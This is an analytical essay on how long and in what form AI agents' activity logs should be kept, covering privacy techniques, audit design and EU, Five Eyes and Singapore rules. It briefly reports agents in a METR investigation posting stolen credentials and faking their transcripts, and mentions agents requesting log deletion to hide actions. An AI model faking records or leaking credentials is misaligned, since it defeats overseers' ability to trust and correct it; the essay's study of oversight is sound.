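Thirty days is enough for many investigations. The traveller with the wrong ticket to Oslo will notice within a week. OpenAI's staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 19 July, nine days after an agent first posted them, and the warning they had missed was 22 days old by then. A 30-day log would have covered all of this, but someone would then have had to stop the deletion so that METR could read the transcripts.

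Fraud often takes longer to discover. If an agent sells a fake ticket on 12 November for a concert in April, the buyer may find out only at the door. By then the sale would no longer be in a 30-day log, but it would still be in a 180-day log. Card networks commonly let customers dispute a payment for up to 120 days, so a 30-day log would also be too short for many ordinary disputes.

A deployer doesn't have to keep all records for the same length of time. In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie, an engineering professor at Lancaster University, describes an imaginary home assistant that adjusts the heating and charges the car. By default, such an agent accumulates plans, cached data and notes on the household's routines. Navaie would label everything from one run with the same code, so that a single command deletes all of it everywhere. A separate audit trail would hold only the essential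 facts about each event and expire on its own schedule.

If the deployer of the agent that makes 20 calls a day kept full records for 30 days and then only bare ones until day 180, an intruder would get 600 calls with their contents and 3,000 without. The bare records would reveal much less. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, an attacker who saw only the names and order of the tools did worse than one who guessed blindly. But an airline could still use an exact time to match an entry to its bookings, so the bare records should give only approximate times. The deployer could still use them to confirm that a particular agent had used the marketplace on the day the fake ticket was listed, and the marketplace would have the listing.

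### Watching without storing

Real-time monitoring needs no log, but it works best for rules that a program can apply immediately, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also pause a doubtful purchase until the user approves it, as banks hold suspicious payments. Some harms are visible only across many agents. To detect price collusion, for example, a monitor has to compare what several agents charged, so it must store their prices and identifiers for a while.

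The deployer could also store only what the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 1 call in 1,000, the agent in the table would leave three or four records in 180 days instead of 3,600. A fraud the monitor missed would leave no record. Somebody also has to act on the flags, and OpenAI's on-call team let the June test run continue.

### Statistics with noise

A regulator who wants to know how people use agents may not need individual records. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing totals protected by differential privacy, which means that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy.

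Suppose 8,000 of a deployer's users had an agent order prescription medicine in November. One user can change this count by at most 1. The deployer adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, so if ε is 0.1, the published figure is usually off by about 10. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a neighbour was among the 8,000 could be at most 52.5 per cent sure after seeing the figure.

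Counting calls is harder because one agent can add 600 to the month's total, so the noise has to be 600 times larger and the figure will typically be off by 6,000. Protection also weakens as the regulator asks more questions. By the simplest accounting, 100 questions at an ε of 0.1 add up to an ε of 10. At that level, one agent's records can change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.

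Totals designed to hide each person's contribution could show that hiring agents reject women more often than men, but they can't identify a fraudulent seller. The deployer also has to keep the underlying records until it has added them up, after which it can delete them.

### Logs that the user keeps

Another option is to keep the log on the user's own device and give a third party only a hash of each entry. If a ticket is wrong, the user gives the airline the relevant entry, and the airline recomputes the hash. If the user has altered even one character, the result won't match the hash the third party holds. If each hash also covers the one before it, removing or reordering entries breaks the chain.

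This works much better for users who want to complain than for users accused of wrongdoing. A fraudulent seller can discard the log, and although a court might hold that against the seller, it can't read the missing entries. A hash also proves only that an entry hasn't changed since somebody lodged the hash. Some agents in METR's investigation faked their transcripts, and hashes of those false records would still have been valid.

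The hashes themselves can expose the user. Suppose an entry contains a four-digit clinic code, 1234, and the software records its hash, which begins 03ac6742 under the standard function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256, but there are only 10,000 four-digit codes, so anyone with a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the match. Phone numbers are hardly safer, because there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers and one high-end graphics card can try about 20 billion hashes a second. The same number also produces the same hash everywhere, so the hash works as a shared pseudonym even if nobody guesses the number.

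The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software combines with the value before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, trying every possibility at the graphics card's speed would take more than 10^20 years. Each entry needs its own salt, and the user has to keep it secret. Websites that store passwords usually keep the salt beside the hash, which defeats precomputed tables of hashes but would not protect a four-digit code. Secret salts also let the user delete an entry, because once the entry and its salt are erased, the hash that stays in the chain no longer reveals its contents.

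### Who may search

Whoever keeps the log can limit how much detail others see and how many records they can read. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, an outsider might get totals only, records without names, or fully identifiable records. The outsider might be able to read everything, run only approved searches, or request particular records by showing a compelling need. For example, an airline with one disputed booking needs only one record.

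Some regulators need names in bulk. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American derivatives markets, collects the identities of traders above a certain size to add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records.

These rules can restrain employees, researchers and regulators, but a court can override them. In the ChatGPT case, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample instead of the results of an approved search. A deployer can't hand over records it properly deleted before anyone asked for them.

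### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but the duty applies only to "high-risk" systems and hasn't taken effect as of December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. The article specifies what the logs must include only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result.

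Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system in their work, such as an employer with a hiring agent. A company that runs an agent and offers it to the public would usually be a provider, while a private person who uses an agent to book a flight is neither a provider nor a deployer.

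The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

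Most personal agents will probably fall outside the logging duty. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system belongs in Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a listed use. Booking flights isn't on the list. A company can't avoid the duty by splitting a hiring agent into several smaller ones, because it has to assess them together, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

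The GDPR, by contrast, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and a deployer's logs are personal data even when pseudonymized. It sets no number of days, so a company has to justify whatever period it chooses. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for companies' deletion schedules. But the Act makes that minimum subject to data-protection law, so it doesn't simply override the GDPR. A company could probably reconcile the two most easily by keeping events for six months and deleting the user's words much sooner, since Article 12 mostly doesn't say what a record must contain. The six-month minimum doesn't apply to agents outside the high-risk categories, so a company can't cite it as a reason for keeping their logs.

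Security agencies want more to be logged. In May 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026). According to TechInformed, it tells organisations to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions, to log every change in an agent's identity or permissions, and to hold requests to delete logs until a person has approved them.

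That last rule makes sense when an agent requests deletion to hide what it did, but it conflicts with Navaie's single command for deleting a run. Because Navaie keeps a separate audit trail, the user could erase the contents immediately, while removing the bare record early would require a reviewer's approval.

The guidance isn't binding, and neither is Singapore's framework for agents, which Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes as voluntary. The Singapore framework recommends logging an agent's planning and reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Britain is still writing its rules, and its data-protection regulator opened a six-week call for evidence in October to shape guidance and a statutory code, according to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026). Financial firms already have to retain many business records,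 but in September lawyers in *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) were still debating when an agent's activity counts as a business record.

### Harms that surface years later

Keeping logs for six months is too short for some harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over many years, whose bias may become apparent only when someone compares many companies. They conclude that some logs may have to outlast the agent, and that investigators may need to join the logs of successive agents in the same job. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the AI Act, could face the same difficulty because it has five years to bring a case. It can order the companies it supervises to retain data, but it can't recover what they have already deleted.

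Keeping everything for five years would solve this, but it would mean storing 36,500 linked calls for the agent that makes 20 calls a day. Much of the evidence can be kept in a less dangerous form. Bias in hiring is a pattern, so yearly totals of applicants and rejections would reveal it. If the developer keeps the old model and the employer keeps its instructions, investigators can also test the agent on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that Article 18 of the AI Act will also require providers to keep documentation about each system for ten years once the Act's high-risk duties start. Those documents describe the system, not its users.

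Totals wouldn't help a rejected applicant prove what happened to them. The employer could send each applicant a signed copy of the decision and its reasons, and keep only a salted hash of it. Applicants who later suspected discrimination would have their own evidence if they had kept the copy.

The objection is strongest for harms that nobody foresaw, because nobody would have known which totals to keep. A small random sample would help. Suppose a deployer with a million users, each running four sessions a day, kept 1 session in 1,000 for five years and gave each one a new label. Researchers would have more than 7 million sessions to study, but only about seven would come from a typical user, and the labels would not link them. The sample would miss most rare harms, and the text of a session could still identify its user, so the deployer would have to restrict access to the sample.

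### Which agents?

The AI Act covers systems based on their purpose. Chan and colleagues would instead put identifiers only on significant actions, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. An agent that makes 20 calls a day, one of them a purchase, would then leave 180 identified records in 180 days instead of 3,600.

Logging only significant actions is difficult because somebody has to define "significant" in advance. Each call in a telephone scam is trivial by itself, as is each post in a flood of spam. People also learn to stay under thresholds, for instance by splitting a large payment into small ones. And the significant actions are often ones that users would rather keep private. An order for blood-glucose strips would be logged because it is a purchase, while most of the agent's other 19 calls that day might be unlogged searches for a cheap hotel.

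A critic of Chan and colleagues' ID proposal would require full identifiers only for agents used by businesses and governments. To certify that a personal agent is safe, an issuer would need to know its model, its task and everything it remembers about its user. Most people live in countries where the state could abuse a registry of this information. A personal agent would instead carry a user ID, much like a social media account, and perhaps the model's version. A court could order the platform to reveal the user.

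This rule puts the heaviest duties on the organisations with the most power, but the line between organisations and private people is hard to draw. The seller of fake concert tickets is a private person, and so are many telephone scammers. A freelancer's agent may book a family holiday and invoice a client in the same hour. The rule also leaves users exposed, because when a personal agent deals with an airline's agent, the airline's log contains the traveller's requests, however little the personal agent reveals about itself.

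He and colleagues report that companies selling identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline. Leading vendors register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation, and let the operator audit it continuously. This is reasonable inside a company, where the employer already knows its staff and an agent that nobody owns is a security risk. But a consumer's agent deals with strangers, and He and colleagues object that platforms have repeatedly exploited people's identities after obtaining them.

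One proposed system lets each service decide whether to demand proof. Services lose no privacy by demanding it, and a record of who is calling is useful to them, so many may ask for proof even to show a weather forecast. A rule against demanding proof for low-risk requests would protect users more than leaving the choice to the services.
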